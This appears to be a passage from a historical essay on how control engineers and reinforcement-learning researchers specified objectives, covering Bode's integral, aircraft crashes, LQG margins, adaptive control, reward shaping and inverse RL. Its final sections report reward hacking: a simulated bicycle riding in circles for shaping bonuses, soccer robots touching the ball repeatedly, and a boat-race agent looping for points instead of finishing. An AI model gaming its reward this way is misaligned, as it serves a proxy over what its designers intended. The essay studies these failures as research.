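The logarithm is negative where feedback helps and positive where it does harm, so the negative and positive parts must balance exactly. In a 1989 lecture later printed in a journal, Stein (2003) compared the designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt around but never gets rid of any.

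Suppose engineers want to halve all errors at frequencies up to 10 radians per second (rad/s), or about 1.6 cycles per second. This contributes 10 × ln 0.5 = −6.93 to the integral. If their equipment responds predictably only up to 20 rad/s, the band from 10 to 20 rad/s has to contribute +6.93, or 0.693 for each rad/s. Even if the engineers spread this increase evenly, feedback doubles the errors in that band, since e^0.693 = 2.

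When the machine is unstable, reducing errors in one frequency band increases them more in another. The integral then equals π times the sum of the real parts of the machine's unstable *poles*, the roots that describe growing motions. A pole at 3 rad/s means a small deviation grows as e^(3t), about twentyfold each second. This pole adds 3π = 9.42 to the integral, so the upper band now has to contribute 16.36, and feedback makes errors there about five times as large. Stein first heard this version in 1983, in a talk by Jim Freudenberg.

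In theory, engineers could spread the harm over such a wide range of high frequencies that nobody would notice it. The table shows how much this would help if feedback must still halve errors at frequencies up to 10 rad/s.

| Upper end of the usable band | Errors above 10 rad/s, stable machine | Errors above 10 rad/s, unstable pole at 3 rad/s |
|---|---|---|
| 20 rad/s | 2.0 times as large | 5.1 times as large |
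| 40 rad/s | 1.26 times as large | 1.7 times as large |
| 110 rad/s | 1.07 times as large | 1.2 times as large |

Stein objects that the controller has to shape the loop precisely over this whole range, which real hardware doesn't allow because structures bend, motors respond slowly, and computers sample at limited rates. He calls the range over which the hardware behaves predictably the *available bandwidth*. Engineers can widen it with better equipment, but not with a more sophisticated controller.

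### From telephones to gun control

Nyquist's paper came only about five years after Black's ferry trip, while Maxwell's paper came about eighty years after Watt's governor. This is the clearest case so far of capability-driven work producing a general theory. AT&T wanted a product, its amplifiers did not follow the existing rules, and one of its own staff found out why. But AT&T was an unusual firm. It expected to run long chains of amplifiers, so a small improvement in each was worth a great deal, and it employed people like Nyquist, who had a doctorate in physics. Its need for secrecy also slowed the spread of the idea, and Black said the company did not let him publish early.

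The theory did not spread to other industries by itself. Åström, in *Automatic Control Emerges*, counts more than 600 instrument companies in the United States by the mid-1930s, besides makers of governors and autopilots, and notes that engineers in these fields did not recognise how similar their problems were. In 1934 Harold Hazen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a theory of *servomechanisms*, machines that make a heavy object follow a position signal. Hazen seems to have known Nyquist's work, but according to Bissell he did not see how closely a servomechanism resembles a feedback amplifier. In Germany, Winfried Oppelt compared the control of aircraft with that of pressure and temperature in 1937, but he published in an aeronautical journal and few people outside that field read it.

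By the Second World War, aircraft had become too fast for gun crews, who might need 14 people to find a target, predict its path and aim. A US government committee, founded in 1940, paid for work on automatic aiming at Bell Laboratories and MIT, and Hazen ran its division for gun control. Mindell's *Between Human and Machine* describes how the committee brought together four separate engineering cultures: the Navy, the Sperry Gyroscope Company, Bell Laboratories and MIT. In 1943 Albert Hall of MIT presented a thesis that applied Nyquist's test to servomechanisms. American industry eventually built 40,000 units of one gun controller from MIT's Servomechanisms Laboratory.

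Åström asks why this unification did not happen earlier at Bell Laboratories or the instrument companies, and points to large research groups from many disciplines. Companies had been willing to pay for a theory of their own machines, but only a government with an urgent military problem brought together people who worked on different ones. After the war the laboratories published their methods, and by 1960 there were at least 36 textbooks in 14 countries.

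### Stein's warning

Even so, many later control engineers barely knew the sensitivity integral. Gunter Stein, who designed aircraft controls at Honeywell, came across it only once as a student in the 1960s, in an optional reading. In his 1989 lecture, "Respect the Unstable", he argued that people in his field had come to value abstract mathematics over its physical consequences.

Stein's best evidence was the X-29, an experimental American aircraft with forward-swept wings. It had an unstable pole at 6 rad/s, which made flying it by hand like balancing a one-foot stick. The flexing of its body and the speed of its computers limited the available bandwidth to about 40 rad/s. Several teams, including one at Honeywell, used modern automated design methods and accepted only late in the work, after heated arguments, that no controller could meet the specification. Stein showed that they could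 have learned this at the start from a short calculation with Bode's integral. Feedback had to amplify some errors by a factor of at least 1.75, which left a phase margin of about 35 degrees where military rules required 45. He calculated that 45 degrees would have required about 80 rad/s of available bandwidth, twice what the aircraft had. The authorities had to relax the rules before the X-29 could fly.

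Stein opened with the crash of a prototype of Sweden's Gripen fighter on 2 February 1989. One wing hit the ground as the aircraft came in to land, and Aeroseum's *The Gripen* describes the fuselage rolling over and over. The pilot, Lars Rådeström, survived with a broken arm. The Gripen was also unstable, though it diverged only about half as fast as the X-29. Its control surfaces could move only at a limited speed, so when the controller commanded large, rapid movements, the surfaces fell behind and the aircraft began to oscillate.

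Bode's integral applies only indirectly to the crash, because it assumes a linear system and a control surface moving at its top speed does not respond linearly. Stein treated the speed limit as a loss of available bandwidth for large movements. With an unstable pole at 3 rad/s, a drop in bandwidth from 40 to 10 rad/s would raise the smallest possible amplification of errors from about 1.3 to 2.6, if it is spread evenly over the band. The crash is therefore good evidence that unstable aircraft leave little room for error, but weaker evidence than the X-29 that designers had forgotten the integral. Saab, the manufacturer, redesigned the controller, but a second Gripen crashed in August 1993 for similar reasons, which shows how a local patch can fail. A further redesign succeeded.

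### How the telephone results fare on the four tests

Nyquist's criterion does very well on coverage. Nyquist stated in advance that the loop must be linear, its response to a brief disturbance must die out, and it must stop transmitting at high frequencies. He also gave an example that breaks the last condition, in which the curve suggests a stable amplifier. When he added the small stray capacitance that any real circuit has, the curve enclosed the point 1, indicating instability. *Regeneration Theory and Experiment* emphasises that the criterion does not depend on any particular circuit, and the wartime work extended it to guns.

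Theory also has a better record of prediction for feedback amplifiers than for governors. Nyquist's rule implied that turning up a singing amplifier might silence it, which no older rule would have led an engineer to expect. But Black's experiments had already cast doubt on the simplest older rule, so Nyquist was partly explaining a known anomaly. Stein's calculation for the X-29 closely matches measurements from its test flights, but he made it after the design teams had struggled with the problem.

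Engineers could now measure a loop, see how much margin it had, and reshape the part of the curve that came too close to the point 1. Before building a circuit, they could also use Bode's relation between strength and delay to estimate how much feedback it could support.

The sensitivity integral is the strongest result on limits in the history of control up to 1945. It covers every linear controller that keeps the system stable, including ones not yet invented, as long as the hardware has finite bandwidth. It also shows that engineers can do better only by using faster hardware or a less unstable machine. But it sets only the total harm, so the designer still has to decide which errors matter most.

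## How control engineers specified what a system should do, 1918 to 1990

A good telephone amplifier reproduces the voice that enters it, so AT&T's engineers never had to debate what one was for. Aircraft designers had a harder problem. They wanted airplanes that pilots could fly safely and easily, but ease was a feeling that nobody knew how to measure. Between 1918 and 1943, American engineers turned pilots' opinions into requirements that a designer could check. After the war, control theorists tried a more mathematical approach, in which an engineer writes down an objective function and a computer finds the controller that minimises it.

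### Should an airplane be stable?

An airplane is *inherently stable* if it returns to steady flight after a gust even when the pilot lets go of the controls. When Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian, was a student in the late 1930s, his professors took the need for such stability for granted. In Invention & Technology, his article *How Did It Become Obvious That An Airplane Should Be Inherently Stable?* traces how they came to this view. A more stable airplane is harder to turn. Bicycles are unstable, yet children ride them easily, and once children have learned, training wheels only get in the way.

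The Wright brothers' 1903 airplane was also so unstable that hardly anyone else could have flown it, according to Abzug and Larrabee's *Airplane Stability and Control* (2002). In 1911 the British mathematician G. H. Bryan published the first rigorous analysis of how an airplane responds to a disturbance, and wind-tunnel tests in Britain and at MIT soon followed. With these tools researchers could find out how stable an airplane was, but not how stable it ought to be. Two researchers at Britain's National Physical Laboratory reported the general view that it should be "stable, but not too stable", which gave designers little help in deciding how large to make the tail. Meanwhile, pilots successfully flew unstable airplanes, including the Sopwith Camel, a British fighter of the First World War, and the Curtiss Jenny, on which thousands of people learned to fly.

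In 1921 Frederick Norton and Eddie Allen reported on two years of flight tests for the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the US government's aeronautical research agency. They wrote that in general "a pilot does not know a stable from an unstable machine" and is equally happy with either if the controls are light. In 1935 the designer Kelly Johnson called the reasons for stability "more or less obvious".

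Vincenti attributes the change to the pilots' work. Flights had become longer, so constant correction was more tiring. Landing speeds had risen, and pilots now had to fly blind on instruments and take a hand off the stick to work the radio. A good airplane was one that suited the pilot's job, and that job had changed since 1921 even though the laws of flight had not. Vincenti concedes that the shift is hard to trace, because it happened gradually among pilots, designers and researchers who left little record of their reasoning.

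### Stick force per g

The consensus of the 1930s still contained no numbers. Vincenti (1990) devotes a chapter of *What engineers know and how they know it* to the specifications that supplied them. Robert Gilruth's NACA report, *Requirements for Satisfactory Flying Qualities of Airplanes*, completed this work in 1943. Gilruth and his colleagues first developed instruments and a standard test procedure. They then measured how airplanes responded to the controls and compared the measurements with pilots' opinions of each airplane. By 1941 they had fully tested 16 airplanes of various types.

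One of the measurements was the *stick force per g*. When a pilot pulls the stick back, the nose rises and the airplane's path curves upward, so the wings have to carry more than the airplane's weight. At 3 g they carry three times the weight, and at some higher load they break. The stick force per g is the extra pull, in pounds, that the pilot needs for each additional g in a steady turn. If it is 5 pounds per g, a pilot who pulls with 10 pounds adds 2 g.

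Gilruth wanted the load to rise in proportion to the pull, and he set three limits:

- In fighters and other light types, the force should be less than 6 pounds per g, because pilots of fighters found anything more than this heavy.
- In transports and heavy bombers, it should be less than 50 pounds per g. Their pilots do not manoeuvre continuously, so they can tolerate heavier controls.
- In any airplane, the pilot should have to pull with at least 30 pounds to reach the largest load the structure allows. Otherwise he might overload it by accident.

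The first and third limits leave the designer of a fighter a narrow range. If the structure allows 9 g, the pilot can add 8 g to the 1 g of level flight, so the force has to be at least 30/8 = 3.75 pounds per g, and the acceptable range is 3.75 to 6. For a bomber that allows 4 g, the same arithmetic gives a much wider range, from 10 to 50.

A designer could make the controls heavier by adding friction, but friction hides the air forces that a pilot needs to feel. Gilruth therefore also required the controls to return to their original position when the pilot released them. He set the limits on control forces during landing at 80% of what a pilot can pull with one hand.

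Gilruth's treatment of oscillations shows most clearly how these requirements differ from stability theory. After a disturbance, an airplane can pitch up and down in two ways, one quick and one slow, with the slow one gradually changing its speed back and forth. A mathematician would apply the same stability test to both. Gilruth required the quick oscillation to disappear after one cycle, because gusts set it off and make flight in rough air unpleasant. He set no requirement for the slow one, because tests had shown that its damping had no correlation with how efficiently pilots could fly the airplane. Designers who relied on the theory alone might have added weight and spent money to correct a motion that pilots barely noticed.

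### A cost to minimise

Around 1960 engineers began using computers to find "optimal" controllers. Bissell attributes the rapid growth of the new methods to the Cold War demand for missile control. *Control System Design*, a set of lecture slides by Bernhardsson and Åström, gives several reasons for their popularity, including automated design, the ability to handle many inputs and outputs at once, and the availability of good models for spacecraft and aircraft.

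The usual measure of performance was the *quadratic cost*. In the simplest case it is

J = ∫₀^∞ (q x² + r u²) dt,

where x is the machine's deviation from where it should be, u is the control effort, and q and r are weights that the engineer chooses. A large q makes deviations expensive, and a large r makes effort expensive. In machines with many quantities to control, arrays of numbers take the place of q and r. The textbook chapter *Linear, Quadratic Optimum Control* points out that multiplying the whole cost by a constant does not change which controller is best. In the simple case, then, only the ratio q/r matters.

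Consider a machine that obeys x′ = x + u. Without control, any deviation grows. A controller with gain k applies u = −kx, so that x′ = (1 − k)x, and the machine settles if k is greater than 1. Starting from x = 1, the squared deviation adds up over time to 1/(2(k − 1)) and the squared effort to k²/(2(k − 1)). The cost is therefore

J = (q + rk²) / (2(k − 1)).

Setting the derivative to zero gives k² − 2k = q/r, so the best gain is

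k = 1 + √(1 + q/r).

Optimal control theory adds that no other kind of controller, however complicated, can achieve a lower cost on this machine.

| Gain k | Total squared deviation | Total squared effort | Weight ratio q/r for which k is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 2.25 | None (the formula gives −0.75) |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0, if the machine has to settle |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.125 | 3.125 | 15 |

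The engineer has to choose the ratio of the weights. If x is an airplane's height error in metres and u is the angle of its elevator in degrees, no principle determines how many square metres one square degree is worth. A common starting rule is to divide each quantity by its largest acceptable value before squaring it. For example, if the largest acceptable deviation is 1 and the largest acceptable effort is 2, then q = 1, r = 1/4, and the best gain is about 3.2. The engineer then simulates the result and, if it is too sluggish or too violent, changes the weights and tries again.

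This procedure works well in practice, but it means that the cost function isn't really the objective. An engineer who rejects an optimal controller because its response looks wrong is judging it by an unwritten standard. He adjusts the weights until the design meets that standard, much as Welbury's builders adjusted a governor until the engine ran well.

### Which controllers are optimal for something?

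Some theorists worked backwards from a controller to the cost it minimises. In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control* (1963), Bellman and Kalaba started from an optimal policy, looked for the cost "function or functions" that it minimises, and solved some simple cases. In *When Is a Linear System Optimal?* (1964), Rudolf Kalman asked which controllers minimise some quadratic cost.

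In the example above, an observer who measures a gain of 3 can work out that the ratio is 3² − 2 × 3 = 3, so the controller behaves as if a squared unit of deviation were three times as bad as a squared unit of effort. A gain of 1.5 also makes the machine settle, but the same formula gives a ratio of −0.75, which would mean that the designer wanted deviations. No non-negative weights make this gain optimal unless both are zero, because, as the table shows, a gain of 3 uses the same total effort and leaves a quarter of the deviation. The weaker controller pushes less at first but has to keep pushing for much longer.

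Kalman's general answer uses the same quantity as Bode's work on feedback. A stable controller is optimal for some quadratic cost if and only if feedback does not enlarge errors at any frequency. Feedback with a gain of 3 halves the effect of a constant disturbance, but a gain of 1.5 doubles the effect and so fails Kalman's condition. Bode's sensitivity integral implies that no real hardware can meet this condition, so a controller can be optimal in this sense only in an idealised model.

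The result also depends on which costs the observer allows. The cost ∫(u + 1.5x)² dt is zero for a controller with gain 1.5 and positive for one that does anything else, so this controller minimises it. A similar cost can be written for any other gain. If an observer can choose the form of the cost freely, every controller is optimal for some cost, and calling a controller optimal does not distinguish it from any other.

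Even when the cost must take a restricted form, several costs may fit the same controller. Suppose that a cart has position x and velocity x′, and the cost penalises the squares of both and of the effort. Adding a small multiple of xx′ to this cost leaves the best controller unchanged, because the integral of xx′ is −x(0)²/2 for any controller that brings the cart to rest at zero. The extra term therefore changes the total by an amount that depends only on where the cart started. An observer who knows everything about how the cart behaves still cannot tell which of these costs its designer had in mind. Researchers later met the same difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning.

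### Optimal designs with no safety margin

An optimal controller tolerates large errors in the model if it can measure every relevant quantity. If the motor in the example is m times as strong as the engineer believed, the machine still settles as long as mk is greater than 1. The smallest optimal value of the gain k is 2, so any optimal controller works with a motor that has just over half the expected strength or one that is far too strong. In 1975 P. K. Wong, a student at MIT, proved that this tolerance holds for machines with many motors, even when all their strengths are wrong at once.

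Real machines rarely have a sensor for everything, so engineers typically added an estimator, called a Kalman filter, which works out the missing quantities from noisy measurements. Theorists called the combination *linear-quadratic-Gaussian* (LQG) control and proved that it minimises the average cost. But the first realistic applications were disappointing. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, describe a classified design study for a Trident submarine, in which the LQG controller made the vessel surface unexpectedly in a simulation of moderately rough seas. Another study, for the F-8C Crusader aircraft, ended with a recommendation to modify the design using "common sense pragmatic techniques". Michael Safonov took part in these events, and his account gives his own circle at MIT and Honeywell a large role, but the disappointment is well attested.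 *Airplane Stability and Control*, for example, has a section called "Failed Applications of Optimal Control".

It was possible that these were only clumsy designs. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, showed that the problem was more basic. John Doyle did the work for Honeywell, and his abstract reads in full: "There are none." His example has two linked quantities, one sensor and one motor. Let q be the weight on deviations when the weight on effort is 1, and let σ be the assumed strength of the disturbances when the measurement noise is 1. If the motor is m times as strong as the controller's model assumes, the system can be stable only if

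m < 1 + 1/(df), where d = 2 + √(4 + σ) and f = 2 + √(4 + q).

With q = σ = 1, a motor 6% stronger than expected makes the system unstable. With q = σ = 60, both d and f equal 10, so the limit is 1%. Larger values bring the margin as close to zero as desired. Designers often raised q and σ because they believed this made a controller more tolerant of errors. Doyle added that similar examples exist for machines that are stable without a controller, so this machine's own instability did not cause the small margins.

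Doyle's controller minimises the average value of the objective its designer chose for the modelled machine, but that objective has no term for errors in the model. Designers wanted a machine that would keep working when a motor was slightly stronger than its label, but they hadn't included this in the objective, perhaps because classical methods had always shown the margin on a graph. Many LQG designs do have a good margin, but Doyle concluded that engineers have to check each one.

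### The X-15 and its self-adjusting controller

Another way to deal with a poor model is to let the controller adjust itself in flight. The X-15, a rocket airplane that flew from 1959 to 1968, suited this approach because its controls behaved very differently in thick air and near the edge of space. One of the three aircraft had an *adaptive* controller, made by Honeywell, that raised its own gain until the aircraft was on the verge of oscillating and lowered it when a monitor detected too much oscillation.

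The system flew 65 times. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) praises its handling, especially on the return to the atmosphere, and notes that the designers had not needed to know the aerodynamics accurately. The monitor reduced the gain when it detected oscillation, which was a proxy for approaching instability. But the pilot's own commands could also trigger it without any instability, so it sometimes reduced the gain when the pilot needed it. At other times the gain rose too high, and the aircraft's motions grew.

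On 15 November 1967 this aircraft went into a spin near Mach 5, at about 230,000 feet. The pilot, Michael Adams, recovered from the spin, but by then the controller was in a *limit cycle*, an oscillation that neither grows nor dies out. This prevented him from raising the nose out of the dive, and the aircraft broke up, killing him.

Engineers have disagreed about how far the controller was responsible for the accident. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program* (2008), simulated the flight with one control surface losing 80% of its effectiveness, and reproduced the drift in heading, the dive and the limit cycle. The simulated aircraft survived the same fault with a modern adaptive controller, and they concluded that this controller would have kept all of the X-15's roughly 200 flights safe. That conclusion goes further than their evidence, because they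 had no recorded data from the accident and their simulation did not reproduce the excessive rocking of the wings or the pilot's recovery from the spin.

*The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014), a later investigation based on reconstructed flight data, attributes the accident to a combination of electrical, control and instrument failures. The failures began with arcing in the motor of an experiment on the wing (NASA, 2015), and the electrical disturbance spread to the flight systems. Ground staff did not tell Adams about faults they had noticed. A main instrument, which engineers had modified for a scientific task, did not indicate which mode it was in. The limit cycle contributed to the accident only in combination with these other problems.

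Jeb Orr, who worked on this investigation, explained the limit cycle with the describing function, a classical approximation for nonlinear systems. Engineers already had this method at the time of the flight, so they could have predicted that the controller might behave this way. They had treated the oscillation as harmless, which it was on its own. Decades later, NASA borrowed from the X-15's design for its Space Launch System rocket, but the rocket's adaptive part only adjusts an ordinary fixed controller, and its designers tied it to classical stability margins.

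### The Rohrs counterexamples

During the 1970s theorists proved that certain adaptive controllers were stable, on the assumption that they knew how complex the machine was. Charles Rohrs and his colleagues at MIT tested what happens when the machine has some additional fast dynamics that the designer left out. In their best-known example, the designer's model is 2/(s + 1), a single lag, which is stable at any positive gain. The real machine also contains the faster part 229/(s² + 30s + 229). With gain K, its characteristic equation is

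s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458K = 0.

The machine is stable only if 31 × 259 > 229 + 458K, or K < 17, by the third-degree test from the age of governors. A fixed controller with a gain of 3 would be safe. But an adaptive controller keeps adjusting the gain as long as an error remains, and a small steady disturbance can keep the error from reaching zero. The gain then creeps upward, and when it passes 17 the machine begins to oscillate out of control.

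Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, traced this to parts of the adaptation process with infinite gain, meaning that a limited input can produce an unlimited output. Rohrs (1982) had found such a part in every existing algorithm, and concluded in his thesis that engineers could not confidently use any of the algorithms he studied. The claim was controversial, and when Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) published their paper in a journal, the editor noted that it had already caused years of discussion and printed a commentary by Karl Åström after it.

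Research on adaptive control continued after the counterexamples. According to a timeline by the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021), researchers first developed modifications to counteract the instabilities, and only much later found adaptive controllers with guaranteed margins.

### Robust control

*Robust control* was the response to the failures of LQG. The engineer describes a set of machines that should include the real one and looks for a controller that works for all of them, rather than designing for a single model.

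A central tool is the *small-gain theorem*. Suppose that at each frequency the real machine's response differs from the model's by no more than a known fraction. If the discrepancy shrinks each time it travels round the feedback loop, it dies out and the system stays stable. Nyquist had found a similar rule too strict for amplifiers because it ignores timing. The small-gain theorem is the right rule when engineers know how large the modelling error may be but nothing about its timing.

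For the machine x′ = x + u with gain k, one trip multiplies the fractional error at frequency ω by

k / √(ω² + (k − 1)²).

With a gain of 3, this factor is 1.5 for slow changes, so the model's error there can be up to 67% of the modelled response. At 20 rad/s the factor is only 0.15, and the error can be almost seven times the modelled response. Raising the gain to 30 increases the allowable error for slow changes to 97%, but cuts it at 20 rad/s to 1.2 times the modelled response. These limits assume that the modelling error does not add an instability of its own. Engineers usually know a machine's slow behaviour best and its fast vibrations worst, so they can use the formula to decide how much gain their knowledge justifies.

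When a machine has several loops, engineers also have to consider errors that occur together. In a textbook example based on a spinning satellite, two motors differ from their expected strengths by fractions a and b, and the characteristic equation is

s² + (2 + a + b)s + 1 + a + b + 101ab = 0.

If only one motor's strength is wrong, the satellite is stable even when that motor has almost no strength or a hundred times too much. But if one motor is 10% too strong and the other 10% too weak, the last term is 1 − 1.01 = −0.01, and the satellite is unstable. Checking one loop at a time would have shown excellent margins. Safonov and Fan credit Doyle with a 1979 example of this kind and with 1982 notation for the smallest combination of errors that causes instability.

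In 1981 George Zames introduced *H∞ control*, in which the engineer minimises the largest amplification at any frequency instead of an average. The next year Doyle, Joseph Wall and Gunter Stein showed that performance requirements fit into the same framework. An engineer can represent a requirement such as "keep slow errors below 1%" as a fictitious modelling error. If the system remains stable with this error included, it meets the requirement for every machine in the set. One test therefore covers both stability and performance, which had been separate questions in stability theory. The engineer still has to choose the requirement, including the 1% limit.

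The practical failures clearly mattered. Zames had suggested in 1966 that his mathematics could be applied to poorly known systems, but according to Safonov and Fan, most control theorists treated it as a curiosity and ignored it for a decade. They took it up within about three years of the Trident and F-8C studies. As with Hermite's algebra and the governor, much of the mathematics came first, and people working on failing machines later found a use for it.

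### Did engineers find a theory of objectives?

This work produced no general theory of how to choose an objective. Gilruth's requirements are its most useful result on the question. Their coverage is reasonably good, since he stated which types of airplane and which flight conditions each one applies to. They are excellent design rules, and a designer could also use them to predict pilots' complaints before the first flight, at least for airplanes like the 16 that the NACA had tested. But they establish no limits, because Gilruth remarked that the functions of the controls often conflict without showing which combinations of desired qualities are impossible.

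The rule that every airplane should be inherently stable did not last. Designers now make some fighters unstable to make them respond faster, and automatic controls correct them continuously. Vincenti observes in his Invention & Technology article that these airplanes still feel stable to their pilots. Pilots still need that feel, but the airframe no longer has to provide it by itself. Gilruth printed his reasons beside each requirement, which helps more than a bare number when the technology changes, because an engineer can check whether the reason still holds.

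Vincenti doubts that theory alone could have settled the matter. He borrows the social scientist Herbert Simon's distinction between natural science, which is about how things are, and design, which is about how they ought to be. The right balance between stability and control depended on the needs and limitations of human pilots, so engineers could find it only through a great deal of flying.

Kalman's theorem is a partial exception, because it is a general mathematical result about objectives. It covers a class he stated in advance, and it proves that some stable controllers are not optimal for any quadratic cost. An engineer can use it to reject a wasteful design such as the gain of 1.5. But it gives no reason to prefer a ratio of 3 to a ratio of 15, and it does not show that a quadratic cost describes what anyone wants. Robust control passes all four tests as a theory of how to meet a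 specification despite a faulty model. As a theory of what to specify, it mainly adds the requirement that the engineer state how wrong the model might be.

Control engineers got by without a theory of objectives because they could usually try a design, look at the result and revise the specification. This works only if people see a bad result in time, as Wiener had warned, and recognise it as bad. The X-15's engineers had seen the limit cycle but thought it benign.

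## Reward design in reinforcement learning, 1998 to 2020

Reinforcement learning researchers also had to specify what they wanted, but as a reward instead of a cost. One early failure led within about a year to a theorem about which changes to a reward are safe. Researchers mostly catalogued later failures, though these also encouraged them to learn rewards from people instead of writing them by hand.

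### The bicycle that went in circles

In the late 1990s Jette Randløv, a doctoral student at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen, trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle. The program received the bicycle's tilt and the position of the handlebars, and chose how hard to turn them and how far to lean. Its only reward was a penalty for falling over. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle"), reports that it fell about 500 times on average before it could balance for 1,000 seconds. She thought this kind of training had an enormous practical advantage because the trainer doesn't need to know how to ride, only which states are good and which to avoid.

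Randløv and her supervisor, Preben Alstrøm, then gave the bicycle a goal 1,000 metres from the start. A beginner almost never reaches such a goal by chance, so they added a bonus for riding towards it, a technique called *reward shaping*. They set no penalty for riding away from the goal, and the program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

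A circle with a radius of 30 metres brings the bicycle about 60 metres closer to a distant goal on one half of the lap and takes it about 60 metres farther away on the other. If the bonus is proportional to the distance gained, with no penalty for moving away, 17 laps earn slightly more than the whole trip to the goal, and the program can keep riding. Slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar problem with robots that play soccer. Because goals are rare, a designer may add a reward for getting the ball, and the robot can then earn more by touching the ball repeatedly than by scoring.

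### Which bonuses are harmless

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which bonuses never change the best policy. The bicycle's bonus failed because it rewarded riding in a loop. In Klassen's simplified version, the agent loses 1 point for each step and gets 100 for reaching the goal. The designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal, so a step forward gains 2 points, a step back loses 1, and the two together gain 1. An agent that keeps stepping forward and back eventually collects more than 100 points. If the designer also deducts 3 points for each step back, the two steps together lose 2 points, as they did before the bonus.

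The general solution gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and pays the agent for changes in potential. Height works the same way, since a walker who returns to her starting point has gone down exactly as far as she went up. The formula also has to allow for discounting. In RL, a reward that arrives one step later usually counts for only γ times as much, where γ is a little less than 1. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is

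F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, state A has potential 0 and state B has potential 1. Moving from A to B adds a reward of 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and moving back adds a reward of 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1. The penalty comes one step later, so it is discounted to −0.9 and cancels the bonus. If the designer gave the bonus without the penalty, an agent that moved back and forth forever would collect a discounted total of 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …, or about 4.7.

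The cancellation works on any path. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, its bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Every potential except the first is added once and subtracted once, so the total depends only on where the agent starts and can't make one policy better than another. The extra term in the cart's quadratic cost was harmless for the same reason.

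Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other change to the reward, except multiplying all of it by a positive number, may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment. A bonus that breaks the rule may be harmless in a particular game, but the designer has to study that game to find out.

The theorem leaves the choice of potential to the designer. The ideal potential of a state is the total reward that the best policy would collect from there, but a designer who knew this would already have solved the problem. In one test, an agent had to cross a grid on which each move succeeded 80% of the time, so Ng and colleagues estimated the number of moves left as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. Wiewiora later proved, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, that adding these bonuses has the same effect on learning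 as giving the agent the potentials as its initial estimates. The designer in effect supplies a first guess about which states are valuable, and a poor guess slows learning without changing the goal.

Engineers have mostly not used the rule. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a humanoid robot that learns to run, notes that most successful applications of RL to robots rely on simpler bonuses that lack the guarantee. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues applied eight simple checks to published reward functions for self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them. According to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024), about 20 years after the original bicycle experiment, researchers with better learning algorithms showed that a single agent could reach the goal without a shaping bonus.

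The theorem also does not show whether the original reward was right. It compares the same reward with and without a bonus, so a harmless bonus preserves any fault in the original.

### Working backwards from behaviour to reward

A designer who cannot write a good reward may still be able to point to someone who does the job well. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) uses an expert's behaviour to try to infer which reward she is maximising. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave three methods for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Kalman had asked the same kind of question about controllers in 1964.

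The main difficulty in inferring a reward from an expert's behaviour is that many rewards fit the same behaviour. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that if the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, so this reward fits any expert. The shaping theorem shows that adding any potential-based bonus to the true reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so many other rewards fit too.

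The ambiguity does no harm until conditions change. Suppose that a delivery driver can take a motorway (20 minutes, 15 kilometres) or a back road (25 minutes, 12 kilometres), and she takes the motorway. If she dislikes each kilometre as much as d minutes, her choice shows that

20 + 15d < 25 + 12d,

so d is less than 5/3. She may care only about time (d = 0), or she may dislike a kilometre as much as a minute and a half (d = 1.5). On her next trip the motorway takes 20 minutes and 20 kilometres, and the back road takes 25 minutes and 15 kilometres. A driver with d = 0 would take the motorway again, but one with d = 1.5 would take the back road. A machine that had picked the wrong value would have copied her perfectly on the first trip and then failed on the second.

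To handle this ambiguity, Ng and Russell chose, from the rewards that fit, one under which the expert's behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible. They presented this as a heuristic, since the expert's real reward may not have this property. Watching the expert on the second trip as well would help more, because it would show whether d is above or below 1. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch later proved a general version of this for a common variant of RL, showing that an observer can resolve the ambiguity by watching experts act on the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors.

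*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out how much ambiguity about the reward remains for many kinds of data. It also compares that ambiguity with how much each application can tolerate, so a designer can tell whether it matters for the task. These results set clear limits on what anyone can learn by watching an expert, but they assume a known relationship between what the expert wants and what she does. People make mistakes, and an observer who treats a mistake as a preference will infer the wrong reward.

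### The boat race

The shaping theorem could not have helped with the boat from the first section, because the fault was in the original reward. The game, CoastRunners, gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. Researchers at OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race, and included the game in an internal benchmark. The program circled a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and scored on average 20% more than human players, even though its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. If the researchers had added a potential-based bonus for progress along the course, circling would still have been the best policy.

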